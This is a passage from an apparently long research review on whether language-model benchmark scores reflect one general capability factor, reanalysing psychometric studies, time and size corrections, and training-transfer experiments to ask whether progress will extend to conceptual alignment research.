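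The factors could also predict scores on a task that the researchers had left out of the analysis, once 12 models had taken it. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.85 for tasks that resembled others in the matrix. Errors were higher for tasks that resembled few others, such as bAbI, which asks questions about short artificial stories. Few tasks in these matrices resemble alignment research, so the higher errors are a reason for caution about premise 2.

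As an outside check, the researchers compared their results with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For the 13 models on both lists, the average of the eight skills had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ranking. A plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly, at about 0.86, though the separate skills may still help describe how two models differ.

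### Why the shares differ

The table compares the results. Two of the shares, the lower limit for Burnell and colleagues and the one for Kearns, are calculated from published figures. A dash means no figure is given here.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Factors or components | Share of the first or general one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 3, correlated | at least 58% as a first component |
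| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | 1 general, 1 group | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | – | standard benchmarks | 3 | – |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | 8, uncorrelated | none after rotation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | 5 | 62% |
| Epoch AI | – | benchmarks since 2023 | 1, and 1 borderline | about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | – | 5 benchmarks | first component | 90% |
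| *CogBattery* | 54 | cognitive tasks | 2 | 39% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 1 | 82% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | – | economic benchmarks | 1 | – |

The number of benchmarks has a fairly small effect on the first component's share of the variance. By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.5 guarantees a share of at least 60% with five benchmarks and 51% with forty. The difference shrinks as the correlations get stronger. Krakauer's 90% from five benchmarks implies an average correlation of about 0.87, and forty benchmarks with the same average would still give about 88%.

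The variety of the benchmarks matters more. If all of them correlated as strongly as pairs in the same category do in Epoch AI's data, the first component would explain about 80% of the variance. If they correlated only as strongly as pairs from different categories typically do, it would explain about 70%. Researchers can also reduce variety unintentionally by merging several benchmarks into one score per domain, as *AGC-Bench* does. Merging averages out each benchmark's quirks and leaves more of what they share.

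The choice of method can shift the share of variance attributed to a general factor by about ten percentage points, even when the scores are identical. The correlations that Ilić and Gignac reported imply that the first principal component explains at least 75% of the variance. Their general factor explains only 66%, because the bifactor model assigns some of the shared variance to the knowledge and reading factor and treats some variance as unique to single tests.

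The effect of missing scores is harder to assess. Epoch AI's rank correlations, which average 0.73, imply that the first component explains about 75% of the variance, but its PCA gave only about half. The rank correlations use no filled-in scores and cover only benchmarks that share at least five models with every other one. The PCA includes benchmarks with fewer results and fills in the missing scores. A filled-in score can strengthen a correlation, since it is based on how the model did on other benchmarks, or weaken it if the similar models used to estimate it are poor substitutes. The two analyses also use different benchmarks, and only one uses ranks, so the difference between their results has no single clear cause.

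Random error also lowers correlations, and short tests contain more of it. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.63 among the six tests with the fewest questions (52 or fewer), compared with 0.73 among all 12.

Strong models beat weak ones at almost everything, so a sample that includes both will show higher correlations between benchmarks than one with only the best models of a single year. Near-copies of the same model could also distort the result, but they made little difference for Ilić and Gignac, who got very similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models.

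### Which results recur

Positive correlations and a broad first dimension appear in nearly every analysis. They appear with GPT-3 and models from 2025, in mathematics and creative writing, and whether researchers use PCA, factor analysis or plain correlations. On ordinary public benchmarks, a single dimension typically explains between half and three quarters of the variance. This is good evidence for premise 1, although *CogBattery* shows that a different set of tasks can lower the share to below half.

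The smaller factors differ between studies. Burnell and colleagues separated reasoning from comprehension, while Ilić and Gignac found a group factor for knowledge and reading but none for mathematics. Ruan and colleagues found a component for programming, and Epoch AI found one that mainly distinguishes Claude from OpenAI's models. Haznitrama and colleagues needed no second factor.

The same benchmark can load on different factors in different analyses. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, loaded on reasoning (0.96) in the analysis by Burnell and colleagues, but on specialist knowledge (0.46) and precision (0.39) in the analysis by Maimon and colleagues. MMLU loaded mainly on reasoning in the first analysis, and in the second it shared a factor with tests of grammar and social bias.

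Nobody can yet use these factors to work out where alignment research would fall. The ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed include SciCode, which tests programming for scientific research and had a loading of 0.92. That is some reason to expect the programming side of alignment experiments to follow general capability. None of the ten tests whether a model can judge a research plan or assess a safety case, so the analysis has no loading for the conceptual side of alignment research.

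## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Premise 2 assumes that unmeasured skills will follow the same pattern as those in existing score matrices. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, a "deep" world and a "contingent" one.

### The deep and contingent readings

In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve only that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all the improvements at once.

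Epoch AI finds examples of both narrow and general ability in the history of AI. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at go, could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

A matrix of benchmark scores looks nearly the same whether the benchmarks depend on one shared ability or developers improve separate abilities at the same time. Suppose a rich company's models score 20 points higher than a poor company's on each of ten benchmarks. The rich company may have spent its money on one ability that all ten benchmarks require, or it may have hired ten teams that each raised a different benchmark by 20 points. The ten columns of scores are equally correlated either way, so the first principal component is the same.

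The rich company's models would also be better at an eleventh skill that no team worked on in the deep world, but in the contingent world they would be no better at it than the poor company's. Alignment research, or at least its conceptual part, could be such a skill.

Psychologists have proposed theories that lie between these extremes. In two of these theories, a general factor appears in people's test scores without any single cause.

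### Thomson's overlapping elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson answered Spearman in 1916 with what psychologists now call sampling theory. He proposed that the mind contains many small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on some of them. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that in his model every bond has an equal chance of contributing to a test item. Scores on two tests correlate because the tests draw on some of the same bonds.

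Suppose there are 100 independent elements, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. A person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths on its 60 elements. If strength on each element has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 60. Each element in the first test has a 60% chance of also being in the second, so the two tests share 36 elements on average. Only the shared elements contribute to the covariance, which is therefore about 36, so the correlation is about 36/60, or 0.6.

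With ten such tests, the first component would explain about 64% of the variance in scores, a typical share for language models. Yet the elements are unrelated to one another, and on average fewer than one of them contributes to all ten tests.

Some tests draw on more elements than others. If one test draws on a share p of the elements and another draws on a share q, their correlation averages √(pq). A one-factor model with loadings of √p and √q would give the same correlation. A high loading then means only that a test draws on many of the elements.

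Suppose alignment research skill draws on 30 of the 100 elements and on 30 others that no benchmark uses. It shares an average of 18 elements with each benchmark, so its average correlation with a benchmark is 18/60, or 0.3. The general factor among the benchmarks looks just as strong as before, but it predicts alignment research skill poorly.

Critics of the theory object that some very narrow tests have high loadings, although they should draw on few elements. They also point to seemingly unrelated tests that correlate strongly, and to closely related ones, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, that often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) report these objections in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, but they are unsure how robust the findings are and think it is inevitable that different tests draw on some of the same processes.

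### Abilities that help one another

Van der Maas and colleagues favour a theory called mutualism, whose mathematics comes from models of interacting species. In this theory, abilities start out separate, but growth in one promotes growth in others. For example, a child who knows more words can reason about more things, and reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean.

In their model, each ability grows along an S-shaped curve towards its own limit, and other abilities add to its growth. When growth stops, the level of ability i satisfies

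xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ.

Here Kᵢ is the ability's own limit, Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps it, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The limits are uncorrelated, so nothing makes a person good at everything from the start.

Abilities that help one another even weakly can produce a general factor. If two abilities each add a tenth of their level to the other, their correlation is about 0.2 (assuming equally variable limits). With eight abilities that all help one another to the same degree, every pair correlates at about 0.61, because help also passes indirectly through the other abilities. The first component then explains about 66% of the variance.

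When all the links are equally strong, mutualism implies the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so factor analysis of a single set of scores cannot distinguish the two. Van der Maas and colleagues add that the links can be weak and sparse, and some can be negative, without making the correlations between tests negative.

To distinguish the theories, researchers need to observe abilities as they change. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model based on *g*. With language models, researchers can also experiment by training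 a model on one skill and checking whether others improve.

### Model size, computing power and shared data

Krakauer applies the debate between Spearman and Thomson to language models. If the correlations come from a shared mechanism, such as the network design or the task of predicting text, the general factor is closer to what Spearman proposed. If they come from shared training data, or from later models being better at everything, it is closer to a statistical summary. Companies train their models on overlapping internet text and optimise them for well-known benchmarks, so both kinds of cause probably contribute.

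Model size is one reason scores rise together. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, so size accounts for only about 29% of the variance in that factor. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning expertise that models acquired from their training data. If it is mostly achievement, it is a weaker guide to performance on tasks unlike those in the data.

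Differences in the computing power used for training may also help explain why scores rise together. A developer with more computing power can train a larger model on more text, and the model may learn more about everything in that text. This would improve many skills that nobody had targeted, much as in the deep world, but it would help less with skills that rarely appear in the text.

### A causal study of 1,500 models

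In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which capabilities influence which. They used Open LLM Leaderboard scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks.

Many of these models are versions of the same few base models, which companies train on large amounts of text and others then adapt by fine-tuning. A strong base model can raise the scores of all the models derived from it on every benchmark, so the choice of base model alone can make scores on different benchmarks correlate.

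Across the whole leaderboard, the first component explained 76% of the variance and the first three explained about 97%. Jin and colleagues then separately analysed the descendants of each of eight common base models. Five of the eight groups had nearly the same three-component structure, but the other three clearly differed.

The causal analysis assumes that a few hidden capabilities produce the benchmark scores in the same way for every base model, while the strength of the links between capabilities can vary between base models. Under these assumptions, the causal order of the capabilities can be inferred from differences between base models, but not from a single correlation matrix. The method worked best for models built on four base models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen.

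It yielded three capabilities in a fixed order: general capability, instruction following and advanced mathematics, each affecting the next. General capability corresponds closely to scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a broad set of reasoning tasks. Its direct link to mathematics was close to zero.

General capability appears to depend mainly on the base model. A curve based on the computing power used to train the base model and whether it had been fine-tuned explained 57% of the variance in BIG-Bench Hard scores. Instruction following depends much more on later training. If the sources of variation are independent, the published link strengths imply that general capability accounts for only about 14 to 38% of the differences in instruction following between models with the same base.

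Jin and colleagues also tested the order by fine-tuning models to follow instructions. The effect on mathematics was mixed:

| Base model | Instruction following, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Mathematics scores improved only for the Qwen models. Jin and colleagues note that some of the gain may come from following the required answer format rather than from better mathematics. When they repeated the causal analysis with two more base models, the link from instruction following to mathematics held up, but the link from general capability to instruction following was fragile.

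The exact order is therefore uncertain, and the study covers only small models and six benchmarks. But it shows how the first component can be large even when some skills improve mostly through training specific to them. If alignment research is such a skill, a stronger base model would help, but developers would still need to train models for it.

### Does training on one skill improve others?

Epoch AI considers its "Claudiness" component mild evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums developers spend on specialised training data, including reinforcement learning tasks for particular industries, might be stronger evidence. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earn rewards. But Epoch AI notes that developers could be buying specialised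 tasks even if training on them improves many other skills.

Some experiments have found that training on one kind of task improves performance on quite different ones. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games improved algebra performance by 21.8%, even though the models remained poor at the games. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports that training one model on 100 different game tasks improved its performance on separate reasoning problems more than training on mathematics or code did.

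In other experiments, transfer depended heavily on the skill. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models separately on each of six domains, using 3,000 examples per domain. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains, but scores in logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and questions about tables needed training in the same domain to improve. The pattern was much the same in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

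*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

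Training on logic improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics barely improved logic scores. Both teams suspect that the base model's earlier training had included a lot of mathematics, so it needed only a little more training of any kind to make use of it. The earlier training had included far less material like the logic problems, so the model had to be trained on those directly.

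Some of the apparent transfer may come from models learning to give a usable answer. On the science test, which has four options per question, the model started at about 10%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, and any training that fixed this would have raised its score. Cheng, Hao and colleagues tried to rule this out in their own experiments by training until scores levelled off and by checking the larger model, which was better at following instructions from the start.

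Researchers disagree about which training domains most improve performance in others. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found that training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Mathematics was among the least useful domains for improving others. In every domain tested, training on a mixture of all six domains worked better than training on any single one. A month later, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ranked mathematics as the most useful of four domains for improving others, and the hardest to improve by training on something else. The two results are not directly comparable, because the second paper uses different domains and compares guaranteed minimum accuracies rather than ordinary scores.

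Training on one skill can also harm another. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38% to 25%. *Gym-V* (2026), which covers visual tasks, attributes the worst cases to a default strategy that works in the training domain but fails elsewhere. It also found that training on logic helped with cognition tasks about twice as much as training on cognition tasks helped with logic, so some skills may be prerequisites for others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on puzzles helped with mathematics but not with coding.

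Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

According to their theory, reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. Suppose a model uses strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and training on mathematics leaves only A and B. On a new task where only B works, the model's chance of choosing the right strategy rises from 30% to 37.5%. On a task where only C works, it falls from 20% to zero. The effect on a new task therefore depends on the training problems, the task itself and how often the base model used each strategy.

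An analysis of the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions partly supports this. After training, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 in samples of equal size. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of those strategies may have been new, or the base model may have used them too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

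These results fit neither a fully deep world, where training on mathematics would improve logic about as much as it improved mathematics, nor a fully contingent one, where it would improve only mathematics. The experiments that report model size used models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, so larger models trained on far more domains may transfer skills better. Most of the domains studied also have answers that a program can check, unlike much of alignment research.

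### What the readings imply for alignment research

In the deep world, raising a model's general capability also raises its alignment research skill, including the conceptual part, so premise 2 holds. In the contingent world, that skill improves only if somebody works on it. Companies have strong reasons to train models for programming and AI research, but they may have weaker reasons to train them to judge a safety case, and that work offers fewer clear rewards to train on.

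Thomson's theory suggests that general progress in AI would help some kinds of alignment research more than others. Experiments on reward hacking use much the same programming, statistics and experimental design as other AI research, so models should get better at them even if nobody trains for them. Conceptual research shares fewer elements with other AI research, although both involve following long arguments and finding errors in them. Under mutualism, progress in other skills would help conceptual research only if those skills are linked to it, and the transfer experiments suggest that such links can be weak or run mainly in one direction.

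The evidence so far suggests that scores on different benchmarks rise together partly because of shared abilities and partly because of separate work on each benchmark. This makes premise 2 plausible for experimental alignment research but leaves it doubtful for conceptual research.

### Testing an unusual skill

Epoch AI proposes a more direct test. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures an unusual skill and whose questions and answers are absent from the models' training data, then check whether scores on it correlate with general capability. A strong correlation would favour the deep world, since no developer would have worked on that skill. A weak correlation would favour the contingent world, provided the benchmark was reliable and neither too easy nor too hard for the models.

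Epoch AI sees two difficulties with finding unusual benchmarks. Outsiders don't know what companies have trained their models on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, so a search for unusual benchmarks may turn up a biased selection. The adapted psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to ten models come close to this proposal, but they have the first problem, because the models may have been trained on descriptions of the original tests, which are easy to find online.

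Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that models have a single underlying ability, because Thomson's theory also predicts a strong correlation if the unusual task draws on enough of the same elements as the other tasks. For forecasting alignment research skill, though, the cause matters less than whether untrained skills improve along with the rest. The most useful unusual benchmark for this forecast would be a set of unpublished alignment research problems, with conceptual and experimental problems scored separately.

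## How time trends, model samples and benchmark choice affect the factor

The size of a general factor depends partly on which models and benchmarks are in the score matrix. Release dates have a large effect because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. A matrix that covers several years will therefore contain strong correlations even between otherwise unrelated skills.

### Correlation from progress alone

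Imagine two skills that each have two parts. One part depends only on a model's release date and is the same for both skills. The other varies independently between models of the same date, with a standard deviation of 1.

In a sample that covers many years, the shared part might have a standard deviation of 3. Each skill then has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, and the two have a covariance of 9, so their correlation is 9/10, or 0.9. Among models released within a few months of each other, the shared part might have a standard deviation of only 0.5, which makes the correlation 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The last column below shows how much of the variance the first principal component would explain if there were ten such skills instead of two.

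| Spread of the time trend | Correlation between two skills | First component with ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (many years) | 0.9 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.5 (a few months) | 0.2 | 28% |

In all three rows, the skills are unrelated once the date is accounted for, so a model's result on one test doesn't help predict whether it beats its contemporaries on another. A researcher who had only the first sample might still conclude that one ability explains 91% of the differences between models.

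Epoch AI warns that its rank correlations depend partly on how far apart the models' release dates are. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would put models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and over such a short period it could easily rank some models differently from other benchmarks. In a newsletter about the same analysis, Epoch AI adds that wide date ranges help explain some of the high correlations for METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, on which current models do differ.

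### Subtracting the trend

Krakauer tried to measure how much of the general factor comes from progress over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores are missing, so his main analysis uses the 19 models that have scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond.

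For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores against release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. A model above the line did better than expected for its release date. Release date accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. Typical scores rose by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and by 34 on MATH.

After this correction, the first component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71. Krakauer compares this with an average of 0.82, which comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. For these five, the 90% figure implies an average of about 0.87 before the correction. Among the 22 models that had taken a set of four benchmarks without GPQA Diamond, the first component's share fell from 93% to 81%.

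The drop is modest because models that beat the trend on one benchmark also tend to beat it on the others, unlike the models in the invented example. If the date accounts for 60% of the variance on each of two benchmarks, and the models' distances from the trend correlate at 0.71, the overall correlation is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.71, or 0.88. About two thirds of that comes from the date.

The correction may remove too much or too little. If companies have been improving a single underlying ability year after year, that improvement belongs to the general factor, and subtracting the trend discards it. The correction may also miss some differences between models, because a straight line can't fully capture progress that slows as scores approach 100%, and release date doesn't reflect model size. For example, Anthropic announced the small Claude 3 Haiku and the large Claude 3 Opus together, and Opus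 is better at nearly everything. Differences like this still contribute to the 77%.

### Comparing periods with very few models

Krakauer also split the models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using the set of four benchmarks. The last column of the table corrects a scaling error in the published eigenvalues.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Second eigenvalue, published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
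|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The eigenvalues of four standardised benchmarks must add up to 4, and with only three models, at most two of them can be above zero. If the first component explains 79% of the variance in the earliest period, the second must explain the other 21%, which is an eigenvalue of about 0.83, so the published value of 1.24 cannot be right. It is too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, probably because the calculation divided by n when standardising the scores and by n − 1 when computing the correlations. Krakauer's separate test against chance gives the correct values for the two middle periods, 0.24 and 0.42.

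The mistake hardly matters in large samples, but here it changes a result. Krakauer notes that the second eigenvalue exceeds the Kaiser criterion of 1 in the earliest and latest periods, which would suggest two factors. After correction, it exceeds 1 only in the latest period.

That period has four models, too few for parallel analysis, and Krakauer treats its second factor as a description that needs more data. Four models can produce at most three eigenvalues above zero. These must add up to 4, so they average 1.33, and a second eigenvalue of 1.41 is unremarkable. Even if the scores were random numbers, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average, so a share of 64% is weak evidence either that the general factor has shrunk or that it still exists.

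The comparison between the two middle periods is better because each includes all five benchmarks and seven models. The first component explained 92% of the variance in the earlier period and 77% in the later one, and parallel analysis supported exactly one factor in both. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation. He says companies at first all trained ever larger models on more text, then began to differ in model design, tool use and how much they trained for programming.

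This may be right, but he did not test whether the difference between 92% and 77% could have arisen by chance, and with seven models in each group it could have. The difference could also come from the time trend, which probably inflates the earlier figure more because the earlier period covers 13 months and the later one only six. Or it could come from the rise in the average score from 59% to 80% between the periods, which left the later models less room to differ.

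Krakauer also puts particular emphasis on a 6.4-degree turn in the first component's weights when DeepSeek V3 enters the sample. He takes it as a sign that the meaning of general intelligence has shifted. But the old and new weights have a cosine similarity of 0.994 (1 would mean identical), so the component measures almost the same thing as before. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turns the weights by 5.6 degrees, so this one unusual model may account for most of the change.

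### What is left after the general factor

Krakauer then subtracted the first component from the scores of the 19 models and correlated the residuals. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another.

The calculation automatically produces a negative average correlation, so this result is not evidence of trade-offs. When five benchmarks have equal weights, the first component is proportional to a model's average standardised score. Subtracting it leaves each model with five residuals that add up to zero, so a positive residual on one benchmark requires a negative one on at least one other. If all five residuals vary equally, their average correlation must be −1/4, which is almost exactly what Krakauer found.

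The pairs that remain positively correlated are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond had a residual correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had one of 0.53, while the correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond was −0.80. Krakauer calls the first pair "reasoning" and the second "execution". But GSM8K and MATH fall into different groups even though both test mathematics. MATH and GPQA Diamond are the harder tests, and PCA can separate tests by difficulty alone, so these groups may not reflect two kinds of ability.

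The groups were also unstable. The residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle periods, although the negative correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond hardly changed. All these correlations describe only the variance that the first component does not explain, which is 10% in the full sample and 8% and 23% in the two periods.

### Removing the effect of model size

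Kearns examined model size in a much larger sample, the 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks for which parallel analysis retained five factors. The tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, and the models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. He fitted an S-shaped curve to each task's scores against the number of parameters. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task.

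When he correlated the residuals from these curves, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The first component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49% (eigenvalues of 11.70 and 9.34 out of 19). Size accounts for about a quarter of the average correlation. This may understate the effect of scale, because models of equal size can be trained with very different amounts of text and computing power.

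Kearns goes further and infers that the dominant factor was an illusion, because it was standing in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained together. He then built a statistical model in which size influences the factors and scores follow an S-shaped curve. Its largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

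His own comparison undermines this reading. When he fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, its largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve had already split the dominant factor without size. The three factors also rise at different model sizes. One covers counting and simple parsing and improves even in fairly small models, while another covers tasks such as tracking objects as people swap them and improves mainly in the largest. The factors may partly be levels of difficulty, like Krakauer's two groups.

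### A confirmatory analysis of 4,000 models

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the same leaderboard in more detail in *AI Cartography*, using about 88 million answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, given by more than 4,000 models. A factor analysis of every question at once would be impractical, so they repeatedly drew random sets of questions and combined the results.

They compared six structures. The simplest had either a single factor for all benchmarks or a separate, unrelated factor for each one. They preferred a bifactor model, which has a general factor plus one specific factor for each benchmark. Its median comparative fit index was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the single factor and 0.31 for the unrelated factors. So a general factor clearly improves the description of these data, but even the preferred model falls well short of the usual standard of 0.95.

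Questions from different benchmarks share features that the benchmark labels don't capture. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions randomly between benchmarks, some of the more flexible statistical models still fitted well. They caution that bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors in data from people. Nobody knows whether the same is true in data from language models.

They then estimated how each factor changes with model size, controlling for the type of training and who submitted the model. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 units on the general factor and 0.52 on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The change on the other five specific factors was between −0.08 and 0.13. Larger models were thus better at most things, but size made little difference to the abilities specific to most of the benchmarks.

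Models set up for chat, usually ones trained to follow instructions, scored 1.82 units higher than other models on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of instruction following. They scored 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Burnell and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 29 older models, where instruction tuning went with higher scores on some skills and lower scores on others. Neither study shows that the training caused the differences, but both suggest that some skills depend on training choices that a model's general capability does not capture.

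### Near-copies and missing models

Many entries on the leaderboard derive from a few base models, so an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate its evidence. Suppose a sample contains 100 versions of a strong base model and 100 versions of a weak one. Any two benchmarks on which the strong model scores higher will correlate almost perfectly, but the sample provides little more evidence than a comparison of two models. Near-copies can also lower the correlations. If all 200 entries come from one base model, they barely differ in general capability, and most of the remaining differences come from later training.

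Ilić and Gignac found that removing near-copies of models changed their results little. Hardy and colleagues kept the near-copies and adjusted for who had submitted each model. The submitter accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than the type of model or training did.

Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the adjusted general factor, and this ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's own. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly 40 models in its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The general factor therefore separates strong models from weak ones much more reliably than it separates the strongest from one another. This matters for alignment research because the models most likely to automate it are among the strongest.

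Missing scores affect which models are in the sample. Few models have scores on both old and new benchmarks, so an analysis that requires complete results, as Krakauer's does, tends to lose the oldest and newest models. This narrows the range of capability and lowers the correlations. If an analysis instead computes each correlation from all the models with scores on both benchmarks, some pairs of benchmarks will cover six years of models and others six months, and the pairs that cover six years will look more closely related.

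Kearns points out that companies may release only models that do well in internal tests, which again narrows the range. If companies also leave out the benchmarks on which a released model does unusually badly, its published results will look more uniform than its abilities are, and the correlations will be too high. This could affect Krakauer's results, because he took most of his scores from companies' own reports.

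### Saturated and leaked tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to its maximum. The remaining differences between these models may come mostly from chance or errors in the answer key, so the benchmark's correlations with other benchmarks fall. Krakauer treats scores above 90% as saturated and estimates that MMLU results will level off at about 94%. Saturation can make it seem that models are becoming more specialised when the test has only become too easy for them. In a sample with many older models, the same benchmark can still correlate highly with others because it still separates old models from new ones.

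Contamination occurs when a model's training data include benchmark questions, so that it can answer from memory. This can raise or lower the correlation between two benchmarks. Suppose scores on each benchmark have a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.5. If gains from leaked questions add 1 to the variance of one benchmark's scores, and are unrelated to how the models would otherwise score, the correlation falls to 0.5/√2, or 0.35. If the same models have instead seen leaked questions from both benchmarks, and each model gains the same amount on both, the correlation rises to 1.5/2, or 0.75.

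The second case is more misleading for a forecast about alignment research. If a company prepares its models for all the well-known benchmarks, their scores will rise together, but that preparation may not help the models solve unpublished research problems.

### How much of the factor survives

Krakauer's correction for release date lowers the average correlation from 0.87 to 0.71, and Kearns's correction for size lowers it from 0.64 to 0.48. The first component still explains 77% of the variance after Krakauer's correction and 49% after Kearns's. Most of the general factor therefore remains after each correction, so premise 1 does not depend on comparing old models with new ones or small models with large ones.

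Each analysis corrects for either date or size, but not both, and models can differ in both, as a small model from 2023 and a large one from 2025 do. Krakauer's figure comes from 19 models. Kearns has thousands, but anyone can download all of them, and he tested them only on tasks from a single collection. The share among the best models of a single year, from different companies and on a wide range of tasks, could be well below either figure.

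The relevant figure also depends on the question. Someone choosing between two models released this month needs to know whether, among models of the same age, those that are better at programming are also better at alignment research, so the corrected correlations are the right ones to use. Someone forecasting the next few years also needs to consider the trend, but a trend that many tested skills share is only indirect evidence that an untested skill is following it.

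### Benchmarks chosen because they are easy to grade

All these analyses leave out tasks that are hard to grade. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks chosen from a collection of 204, on subjects from biology to social bias. Each task had to have more than 100 questions and be marked by exact match or multiple choice, and no model could have beaten the average human rater on it. Every task in Kearns's data is multiple choice, and Hardy and colleagues describe their six benchmarks as having relatively objective scoring.

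These benchmarks are scored automatically because thousands of models have to take the same tests, and no group of experts could read all their answers. But a shared format can itself raise the correlations behind the factor, since a model that handles multiple-choice questions well gains on every such test. Automatic scoring also excludes work that people must judge by argument, so the factor doesn't reflect it. Some alignment research is called conceptual because it has to be judged this way. Kearns acknowledges that his tasks are contrived and do not assess safety or alignment.

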